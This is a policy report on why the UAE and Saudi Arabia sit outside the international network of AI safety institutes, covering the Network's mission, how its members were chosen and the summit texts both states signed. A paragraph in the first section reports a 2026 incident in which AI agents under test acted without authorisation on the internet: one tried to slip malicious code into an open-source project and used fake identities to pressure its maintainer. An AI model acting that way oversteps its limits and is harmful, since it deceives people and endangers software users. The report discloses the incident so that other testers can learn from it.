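# The UAE and Saudi Arabia outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

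## The Network and the two countries outside it

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI systems and compare their methods. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are not members, although organisations in both countries build their own AI models and both governments have attended the international AI summits that led to the Network.

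There is no known public record of either state applying to join, declining an invitation or being refused, so it is unclear why they are absent. There is more evidence about what they miss by being outside the Network, which depends mostly on what its members do together.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the three in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. They found that each was a technical body inside government that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers.

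Most of an institute's work centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. An institute might test, for instance, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also researches better tests and writes guidance for companies and other testers.

To find out what a model can do at its best, testers often weaken its safeguards and give it tools and internet access, which is hard to do safely. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident at the British institute in which AI agents under test (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the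 maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and did not monitor it as it ran. It then disclosed the incident, so other testers can learn from the mistake.

Most institutes cannot order anyone to fix a problem. The British institute cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards or hold back a release, as Wählisch points out, and it can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it also regulates the European market. In June 2026, Germany decided to found an institute of the more common kind. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a purely non-regulatory body that the government intends to bring into the international network.

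The institutes also differ a lot in size. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside testing at AI companies, the British institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the American one has substantially less. Both have dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

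### Why governments wanted to compare methods

The result of an evaluation depends on how the testers word the prompts, what settings they use and how they score the answers. The Network's founders had a small demonstration of this ready for their first meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general academic knowledge, on performance in several languages and on "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model makes up things that are not in the text it was given. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reported in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) that small differences in method, and in the techniques used to optimise the model, could affect the results.

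If so, two governments can test the same model competently and still disagree about it. A government also can't do much with another's result without knowing how the testers got it.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They wanted to base policy on reproducible evidence and agreed to try to make their technical methods compatible. Possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets, and setting up shared technical resources. They also said they aimed to form an international network "among key partners". Nearly all of the Network's founders had agreed to the statement.

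The United States, which chaired the Network at first, also had economic reasons. In its launch announcement, NIST wrote of harmonising approaches, avoiding duplicated effort and preventing a patchwork of rules around the world that could hamper innovation.

### The mission statement

The founders set out their terms on a single page, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November. They call their institutes "technical organisations" and the Network "a forum". Nothing on the page allows the Network to make rules, inspect a company or bind a member. They chose four priorities:

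- **Research.** Members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate".
- **Testing.** Members plan to work towards common best practices. This may include sharing the results of national evaluations and running joint testing exercises, in which several members run agreed tests on the same models and compare methods and results. Again, "as appropriate".
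- **Guidance.** Members plan to encourage shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test, "where appropriate".
- **Inclusion.** Members plan to engage countries in all regions, at all levels of development, by sharing information and technical tools, "where appropriate".

Every priority is qualified, and the verbs throughout are "plan" and "may". The inclusion clause matters most to countries outside the Network. On its face, it covers the UAE and Saudi Arabia as much as any other country, since the founders didn't limit it to members or to poor countries. But it includes no list of tools, no timetable, and no procedure for governments to request the tools.

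Members of the Network are also only loosely bound to one another. A member has no right to another member's test results, and the British institute could keep a method from the Kenyans without breaking any promise in the text. This makes it harder to say what a country loses by staying outside than it would be with a treaty. An outsider gives up no legal entitlement, but it may miss what members share in practice, in meetings and joint work.

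Australia's Department of Industry described a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 where the Network presented its third joint testing exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the UK led one on cybersecurity, and Australia contributed to both through four research groups and companies. Kenya is a member of the Network but is not on the department's list of participants.

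### The Network since December 2025

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They confirmed the new name, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) and presented them as a re-focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name drops "safety" and adds "measurement", which fits what the members had mostly been doing.

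In February 2026 the Network's members published a list of points they agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, report enough for others to repeat it, and estimate uncertainty. They should also test in different languages and cultural settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) explains that safeguards may work differently from place to place. This has some relevance to the Gulf, since Arabic is not an official language of any member.

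The Americans attached a political purpose to the same work. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These are one member's stated aims, and the mission statement contains nothing similar.

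The most recent meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, on the margins of another machine-learning conference, and it coincided with the completion of the Network's first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The members plan to turn next to the testing of agents. Reporting on the meeting on 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the current membership:

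- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

These are the same ten members that founded the Network, so neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was a member on 23 July 2026. No announcement of an eleventh member has surfaced since.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE's two best-known model builders, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and G42, are both in Abu Dhabi. TII is a government research body that makes the Falcon models. Its Falcon-H1 family runs from 500 million to 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and its researchers have since made specialised versions with as few as 90 million (Khaleej Times, *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances*, 2026). G42, a technology group backed by Microsoft, helped develop Jais, a family of Arabic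 and English models. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Both TII and G42 signed a set of voluntary safety promises in May 2024 (Stickings, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*, 2024).

The Falcon models are deliberately small by current standards. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, is secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that oversees TII. He said in October 2026 that TII had first competed at the frontier of large language models, then shifted towards smaller, specialised systems, which he thinks cover most of what companies need. He added that the country also adopts the best closed models, whose developers keep the inner workings private. Tests for dangerous capabilities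 matter most for the most capable models, so the UAE may have more use for the Network's methods as a buyer of foreign AI than as a builder of its own.

Al Bannai also argued that whoever builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he called for independent reviews and common benchmarks. This is close to the usual argument for an AI safety institute, but Al Bannai heads a council whose own institute builds models. His interviewer, Becky Anderson of CNN, raised a similar point, saying that the government can be investor, regulator, customer and builder all at once. He acknowledged the tension but said that countries could not wait for a perfect formula.

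Several offices speak for the UAE on AI abroad, but none of them exists mainly to test advanced models. In May 2024, Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, welcomed the country's entry into the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a set of governments that support the G7's principles for AI developers, according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024). At a US-led summit on AI supply chains in June 2026, the UAE delegation included Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, and the telecommunications and digital government regulator, alongside G42, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The UAE government's *The UAEs International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the official policy on the country's role abroad, cites the Friends Group and the national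 Cybersecurity Council as evidence of the country's commitment to safety.

In Saudi Arabia a single body, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), has a larger share of the work. The government created SDAIA in 2019, and it represents the kingdom in international AI bodies. Its researchers also developed ALLaM, a family of large language models for Arabic and English, whereas the institutes that Araujo and colleagues describe mainly test what others have built. In May 2025 the kingdom launched HUMAIN, an AI company under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and HUMAIN took on the development of ALLaM. That August HUMAIN released HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic-first assistant that runs on a version of ALLaM with 34 billion parameters.

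The UAE and Saudi Arabia may lose a lot by staying outside the Network, because members learn how to test by testing together, and a published report may not convey all of that experience. Or they may lose little, because the Network publishes its methods, including its July 2026 guidance, and any government can use them. Other routes may also make up for the loss, such as the UAE's own testing laboratory and the other international groups that the two states have joined.

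## How the founding members were chosen and what joining appears to require

There is no known published rule for joining the Network, so the best evidence of what membership requires is how the ten founding members were chosen. The US government announced them in September 2024. Its list included Kenya, which was not among the governments that had agreed to form a network four months earlier, and omitted Germany and Italy, which were. These changes rule out some obvious explanations for how members were chosen.

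### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of them had no AI safety institute at the time. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted one in Singapore and a safety unit in the EU's new AI Office, in addition to the British, American and Japanese institutes.

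The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* says the signatories pledged to establish institutes, but the text the UK government published is weaker. In it, the leaders praise efforts to create or expand "public and/or government-backed institutions", such as AI safety institutes, so a government could sign without promising to build anything.

The leaders also didn't define the "key partners" who were to form the network. NIST repeated the phrase, again without a definition, in its account of later talks between the American institute and the EU's AI Office. The leaders did say that cooperation should rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity suggests that a partner should have something to give back, though the leaders set no minimum contribution.

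On the same day, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced that her department would help launch the network. The department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes the intended partners as AI safety institutes and other government-backed scientific offices, as long as they were "focused on AI safety" and willing to work with other countries. No organiser is known to have published anything closer to an eligibility test.

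The department added that the network would expand on the American institute's existing work with the British, Japanese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes and the EU's AI Office. Those five partners and the United States became six of the ten founders. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that France had a partnership on AI safety with the UK. South Korea was hosting the summit, and Australia had at least signed the statement. Kenya had no comparable tie that is publicly known.

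Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, listed the members in September when they announced the first meeting. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) calls the ten the "initial members". CSIS had counted Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed in Seoul, but it reported that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at this stage. The two secretaries did not explain the change, saying only that all ten had expressed a shared ambition to advance the science of AI safety and recognised the importance of international coordination.

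The ten founding members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. TIME reported from the meeting that the US Departments of Commerce and State had brought them together. The members had not yet discussed the details of how they would govern themselves and how often they would meet.

The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in its fact sheet for the network's launch in San Francisco that "scientists from non-Network governments" would attend, alongside AI developers, academics and civil society groups. There is no known public list of those governments, so it is unclear whether any Emirati or Saudi scientists were there.

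### The EU's seat

The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds the EU's seat, although American announcements list "the European Union" as the member. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names the Commission, whose AI Office does the Network work. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office as a member of the Network and as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity strand's tests of AI agents.

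Germany and Italy therefore didn't drop out completely. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes them as taking part only through the EU. The Commission also represents France, which has its own seat, so EU representation alone doesn't explain why Germany and Italy have no seats of their own.

Either of two facts may explain France's separate seat, though no organiser is known to have given a reason. In May 2024, two French research institutions, the national metrology laboratory LNE and the computer-science institute Inria, announced a joint programme to evaluate general-purpose AI models. CSIS mentions no German or Italian equivalent. France was also due to host the next AI summit, in February 2025.

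Germany may soon provide better evidence of what joining requires, since it intends to bring its planned institute into the Network. If it gets its own seat alongside the European Commission's, it will be the first government known to have joined after the launch, and its admission may reveal a procedure that outsiders can't see now.

### The search for a procedure

Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Network had no formally stated procedures for determining eligibility or making decisions. They thought it was more a gathering of separate bodies than a single body. CSIS also saw it as an open question whether the Network would stay a closed group of high-capacity countries or admit any country that wanted to join.

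CSIS also observed that in 2024, before the network's first meeting, its members worked by consensus or by opting in to particular projects, because they had not agreed on another way of working. If they still do, a new member would presumably need the existing members to agree, or at least not to object.

Later documents don't set out how members are admitted either. The founders' mission statement contains no admission clause. When the UK government announced the Network's new name in December 2025, it described Britain's role as coordinator but gave no route for new members. The UK AI Security Institute gave none either in its report on the July 2026 meeting. No application process is known. The members may have agreed on internal terms, but if so they don't appear to have published them.

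Observer status is easy to get wrong, because Adan and colleagues describe it in some detail. They proposed three tiers:

- **Core members** would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. They would vote and have access to everything the Network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity.
- **Associate members** would be countries whose government work on AI safety was still new. They would join working groups and use some of the shared resources, but they wouldn't vote.
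- **Observers** would include other governments, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise. They would advise on particular projects.

Adan and colleagues proposed associate membership for countries that did a lot of work on AI safety but that core members were reluctant to work with closely. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could plausibly have joined as associates under such a scheme, but there is no sign that the members adopted it. Without membership tiers, a government is apparently either a full member or an outsider that may be invited to a meeting.

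Adan and colleagues took the phrase "initial members" as a hint that the organisers wanted to expand the Network, but its membership had not changed by July 2026, twenty months after the launch. In 2024, a government that wanted to join would probably have asked the US government, since the American and British institutes and US departments were doing the Network's administrative work. Today it would more likely ask the British government.

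### Testing possible rules against the founders

One way to test a suspected unwritten rule for joining is to check whether all ten founders met it. If any founder didn't, the rule can't have been a firm requirement in 2024. Even if all ten did, the match may be a coincidence.

| Possible requirement | Founders that didn't meet it in 2024 | The UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A named AI safety institute, open or planned (counting the EU's AI Office as one) | Australia, France, Kenya | Neither had one |
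| Signing the Seoul Statement of Intent | Kenya | Neither signed |
| Building frontier models | Australia and Kenya; on a strict definition, most of the others too | The UAE came close; there is less evidence for Saudi Arabia |
| A "government mandated office" that facilitates AI safety and evaluation | None for certain, though Kenya's office is hard to identify | Both had bodies that could have made the claim |
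| An invitation from the organisers | None, as far as is known | No invitation on record |

**A named institute.** Shortly before the launch, CSIS found that Kenya and Australia hadn't clearly said whether they would ever set up an institute. France had an evaluation programme but hadn't named it as its institute. A rule requiring a working institute might also have excluded Canada and South Korea, which were both at an early stage of setting one up.

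The institutes that did exist were mostly small. CSIS put typical annual budgets at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at about 20 to 30 people. It put the UK's budget much higher, at roughly £50 million a year. A country therefore didn't need a large testing operation to join the network.

France joined before naming an institute and now takes part through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). A newcomer may not be able to do the same today. In its July 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute describes the Network as bringing together "Institutes" and does not mention equivalent offices. Members may now expect a newcomer to have an institute, or the wording may just be shorthand.

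Nine of the ten founding members had agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024, and a government that hadn't was unlikely to be on the list of members that September. Signing wasn't strictly required, since Kenya got in without it. Nor did it guarantee a separate seat, as Germany and Italy both signed but got no seats of their own.

**Frontier models** are models at or near the most capable level at a given time. The EU's AI Act has a numerical version of the idea, covering models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. CSIS noted that almost all the developers of such models were American, so most founders would not meet a membership requirement based on that definition. Kenya and Australia would not meet a looser one either. Adan and colleagues named China and the UAE as non-members that were developing AI close to the frontier.

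It makes sense that this wasn't the rule, since a government can test foreign models without having a domestic developer.

Joining appears to require a government-mandated office. All ten founders meet this description, but they wrote it and applied it to themselves. The wording also changed over the year. In May the United States wanted scientific offices "focused on AI safety". By September it was asking for an AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". In the November mission statement, the members describe themselves as institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation".

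The last version is the loosest, because an office can "facilitate" evaluation without employing anyone who runs tests. The drafters may have loosened the wording to include Kenya, or they may have been tidying up the text.

Australia fits this description more easily than Kenya. When the network launched, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, was putting 2.2 million Australian dollars a year into research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea and the United States also announced funding for related work. The Commerce Department's fact sheet lists no Kenyan contribution and doesn't name the Kenyan office that was the member.

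A rule that members had to be invited also fits the evidence, but it explains very little, since somebody has to decide who comes to a first meeting. The US government announced the network, published the list of members and hosted the launch, so it probably had the largest say in who was on the list. No known invitation letters or minutes confirm this or show how much say the British and other partners had.

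### Applying the surviving rules to the two Gulf states

Kenya is the most useful comparison for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. On 22 May 2024, all three appeared in the list of ministers in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The day before, a smaller group of countries had agreed to a separate text, the Statement of Intent, but none of these three was among them. None of the three had a named institute either, and the UAE was well ahead of Kenya in building models. Four months later, only Kenya was on the members' list, and none of the formal criteria in the table explains the difference.

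Geography might explain Kenya's inclusion. The September announcement referred to sharing the benefits of AI "equitably around the globe", and the founders promised to engage countries in all regions. Kenya is the only African member, so including it made the group look less like a club of rich countries. This is a guess, as the organisers didn't explain their choice. The same argument would have supported a seat for a Gulf state, because the Network has no member from the Middle East.

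Both countries had government bodies that could have filled a seat in 2024. In the UAE there were at least three:

- The office of Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, could have taken the seat. It wasn't a testing body, but the mission statement's wording doesn't clearly require one.
- TII had the scientists. South Korea and Singapore both placed their institutes inside research organisations, so a seat for a research institute wouldn't have been unusual. The difficulty is that TII would have been helping to set tests for products like its own Falcon models.
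- The national Cybersecurity Council was another possibility, since much of the testing that institutes do concerns cyberattacks.

The UAE now also has its own testing laboratory, which looks like a better fit than any of these if it has a government mandate and covers advanced models. G42 is a company, so it couldn't have been a member under any of the published descriptions.

In Saudi Arabia the obvious candidate remains SDAIA, which already does this kind of diplomatic work. SDAIA led the kingdom's accession to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of more than 40 countries hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future*.

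SDAIA's case is probably stronger now than in 2024, when it had the same problem as TII. HUMAIN has since taken over developing ALLaM, which leaves SDAIA freer to act as an independent tester if the government wants it to.

No available evidence shows that any of these bodies in either country had a specific mandate in 2024 to evaluate advanced AI for safety. The organisers could have excluded both states on that ground if they had insisted on a scientific office focused on AI safety, as Raimondo's department wrote in May, but Kenya's seat would then have been hard to justify. Under the looser wording of November, either state could have qualified by assigning this work to an existing office. Money wouldn't have been much of an obstacle, given what the smaller institutes were spending.

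### Political alignment

Raimondo's words are the main evidence that politics mattered. In May 2024 she said she wanted the rules on AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", and in September she spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners". She was describing the American approach in general and never said that a member had to be an ally or a democracy. But her department helped assemble the group, and she thought of it in those terms, so a reader could easily conclude that two Gulf monarchies didn't fit.

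Other US government actions that month cast doubt on this reading, at least for the UAE. On 23 September 2024, the American and Emirati national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, issued a joint statement on AI. The White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) refers to a common vision of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to plans for a memorandum of understanding. According to *Issued statement on United States and United Arab Emirates cooperation*, a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the two sides also meant to align their regulatory frameworks and work together on ethical AI research and cybersecurity.

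So the Americans were willing to discuss AI safety with the UAE in the same month that they published a list of members without it. Either side may have preferred bilateral talks, or perhaps nobody raised the Network. The public record doesn't favour any of these explanations. The joint statement has no bearing on Saudi Arabia, which wasn't a party to it.

Even if political alignment decided the list in 2024, different people would decide now. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* noted before the launch that the meeting would fall about two weeks after a presidential election, and that Donald Trump had vowed to undo Joe Biden's main AI policy. Trump won, and his administration talks about countering "authoritarian influence" through its work in the Network, but it also included the UAE in its June 2026 summit on AI supply chains. A request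 to join from Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would now go to a British coordinator and to an American government that has no obvious reason to follow Raimondo's view of who belongs.

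## What the two governments signed at the AI summits

The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each ended with at least one joint text. None of these texts is a treaty, and none includes penalties or makes anyone responsible for checking whether governments do what they agreed to do. "Signed" is a loose word here, because the Bletchley text ends with a list of countries "represented" and the New Delhi text with a list of countries "endorsing" it.

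The table compares the UAE and Saudi Arabia with four other governments. Kenya is a member of the Network although it wasn't in the leaders' group at Seoul. Germany agreed to every text but is not a member in its own right.

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Own seat in the Network |
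|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | Not on the lists of 11 February | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including both Gulf states, the United States and China. New Zealand joined the list almost a year later.

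Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, attended the summit at Bletchley Park, The National (2023) reported. Saudi Arabia sent Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the president of SDAIA. He met Viscount Camrose, then the British minister for AI, and an assistant director general of UNESCO, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023). The UAE's TII, which builds AI models, also attended. It is listed under its own name among the universities and research groups in the UK government's list of participants, *AI Safety Summit*.

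In the declaration, the governments assigned most of the testing to developers. They wrote that anyone building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring the systems were safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. They encouraged, but didn't require, developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

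The governments set themselves a looser agenda. They meant to identify risks that worried all of them, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies that would include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". That last phrase is the closest the declaration comes to promising an AI safety institute, but a government could arguably meet it by hiring a few specialists into an existing ministry. The governments added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws.

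In the declaration, the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", a phrase that could easily mislead a reader. If this was the first plan for the Network, both Gulf states endorsed the idea a year before others carried it out without them.

The rest of the sentence makes that reading doubtful. The governments wanted this network to encompass and complement existing and new collaborations, including bilateral ones. That sounds more like a hope for research in general than a plan for an organisation with members. The leaders who wrote the Statement of Intent six months later did not refer to this network either. They cited the Bletchley summit itself and a chair's statement on safety testing from a separate leaders' session there. Still, both Gulf governments can fairly claim to have backed inclusive international research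 on AI safety since the first summit.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, with the Statement of Intent as an annex. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The 27 countries were the ten from the leaders' group and 17 others, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts.

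The ministers were a larger group than the leaders, but they were more specific about the risks of AI. They named models that could help non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

The ministers also recognised their governments' "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their own countries that could pose severe risks. In October 2026, Faisal Al Bannai called for independent reviews of AI models, which is close to what his government had agreed to promote more than two years earlier.

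That promise may require little of either country at present. It applies only to frontier models that a country develops itself and that could do severe harm. The Falcon-H1 models and the version of ALLaM behind HUMAIN Chat are probably too small to count as frontier by current standards. The promise does not cover the many foreign models that people in the two countries use, although the ministers also recognised a role in managing the risks of frontier models deployed in their jurisdictions.

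The ministers' passage on safety institutes matters more for the two states' position outside the Network. The governments planned to "share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", and to work together on safety testing guidelines. They would do this through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute could take part through another body, which in Saudi Arabia could have been SDAIA. The ministers also wanted testing methods to account for cultural and linguistic diversity, a point the leaders didn't make about testing. This was probably one of the more useful lines in the document for the two Arabic-speaking countries.

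On paper, the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed in May 2024 to much of what the Network's members later set out to do. The leaders' plans went beyond the ministers' text by including joint evaluations, incident monitoring, shared technical resources and the promotion of "appropriate research security practices", which presumably means protecting sensitive research from theft or misuse.

The ministers did not mention a network either, only "building partnerships" between safety institutes and other relevant institutions. The leaders mentioned networks twice, in the Statement of Intent, which refers to "key partners", and in the declaration itself. In the declaration, they supported the efforts "of the participants to this Declaration" to create or expand institutes and similar bodies, and said they would nurture networks "between these organizations". Read literally, that means networks among the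 institutions of the eleven signatories. The organisers started from this reading but did not stick to it, as Kenya's later seat shows.

The two texts also differ on political values. The leaders called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The ministers referred to human rights twice but left out democratic values and the rule of law. The drafting history isn't public, so the reason is unclear. The leaders' phrase would be awkward for the two monarchies to sign, which could explain why there were two groups, but a group of 28 may also just have needed plainer wording. The Statement of Intent doesn't contain the phrase either, although the leaders attached it to a declaration that does.

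There is no known record of either Gulf state asking to join the leaders' group or turning down a place in it. The separate promises companies made at the same summit didn't bind their governments.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than three months after the Network's launch. The summit closed with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The UAE signed it and Saudi Arabia apparently didn't, though the published lists of signatories vary.

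The French presidency's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025) lists the UAE as a signatory but not Saudi Arabia. The signatories are 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names.

An English version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries in its list of signatories. It is probably an earlier version, because the list mixes governments with organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face and includes Estonia twice. The UAE is on this list too, but Saudi Arabia isn't.

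Climate Action counted 61 signatory countries, three more than the Canadian and French lists include. The French presidency had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Deccan Herald's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, so Saudi Arabia could have signed late.

Arab News' *Saudi FM heads Kingdom’s delegation at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, led the delegation on behalf of the crown prince. The Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) named Al-Ghamdi and the ambassador to France among those at the opening. Al-Ghamdi gave a speech on the first day about the kingdom's AI ethics and policies, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025).

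Saudi Arabia is not known to have explained why it didn't sign, but not signing wasn't unusual. Almost a hundred countries took part, so dozens didn't sign, including the United Kingdom and the United States, which didn't immediately explain why either.

Signing the Paris statement also had little to do with testing. The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They didn't mention safety institutes, external evaluations or the new Network. At Seoul, the ministers had hoped to have proposals ready before Paris on the level at which a model's risks become severe, but the Paris statement contains none.

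The British and American institutes stayed in the Network even though their governments had not signed, and the UK became its coordinator that December. The Emirati signature and the lack of a Saudi one are therefore weak evidence of whether either country would be a suitable member.

Nine countries also founded a platform for "public interest AI" at the summit. They planned to help others with data, computing power, training and the auditing of AI systems, among other things. The founders included France and Kenya but neither Gulf state.

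The UAE's largest commitment around the summit was financial. Its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, met President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Macron hosted a dinner for him and a delegation of senior officials, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Emmanuel Macron in Paris to discuss AI collaboration* (2025). The UAE Presidency's *UAE, French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025) reports that the two presidents witnessed the signing of a framework for cooperation on AI.

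The agreement included an AI campus in France built around a data centre with a capacity of up to one gigawatt. Fortune (2025) reported that the French presidency put the investment at 30 to 50 billion euros and called the campus the largest in Europe dedicated to AI. In May 2025, the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA formed a joint venture to build a campus in the Paris region. They expected the site to reach 1.4 gigawatts eventually, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA launch joint venture* (2025).

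The deal gives the UAE a close working relationship with France, a founding member of the Network. That could help if Abu Dhabi ever wanted France to sponsor its membership or to set up a bilateral testing arrangement. But funding a data centre doesn't build expertise in evaluating models, and the announced plans for the campus include no shared evaluations.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Both states endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, which India hosted. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported endorsements from 86 countries, including the UAE, and two international organisations. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Saudi Arabia is number 70 on that list and the UAE is number 86.

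Saudi Arabia planned to send Al-Ghamdi again. Before the summit, India's state broadcaster reported that his delegation would present projects from Vision 2030, the kingdom's economic reform programme, that use advanced technology for humanitarian and economic purposes (News On AIR, *SDAIA President Dr. Abdullah Alghamdi to represent Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The participants didn't say in the declaration who would host a later summit, so it doesn't settle whether either Gulf state will.

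Most of the New Delhi text concerns access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth. In the short passage on security, the governments recognised the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures led by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks". They didn't mention external evaluations or sharing evaluation data sets, or name any specific dangerous capability. The most specific promise on testing that either Gulf government has made at a summit is still the one from Seoul.

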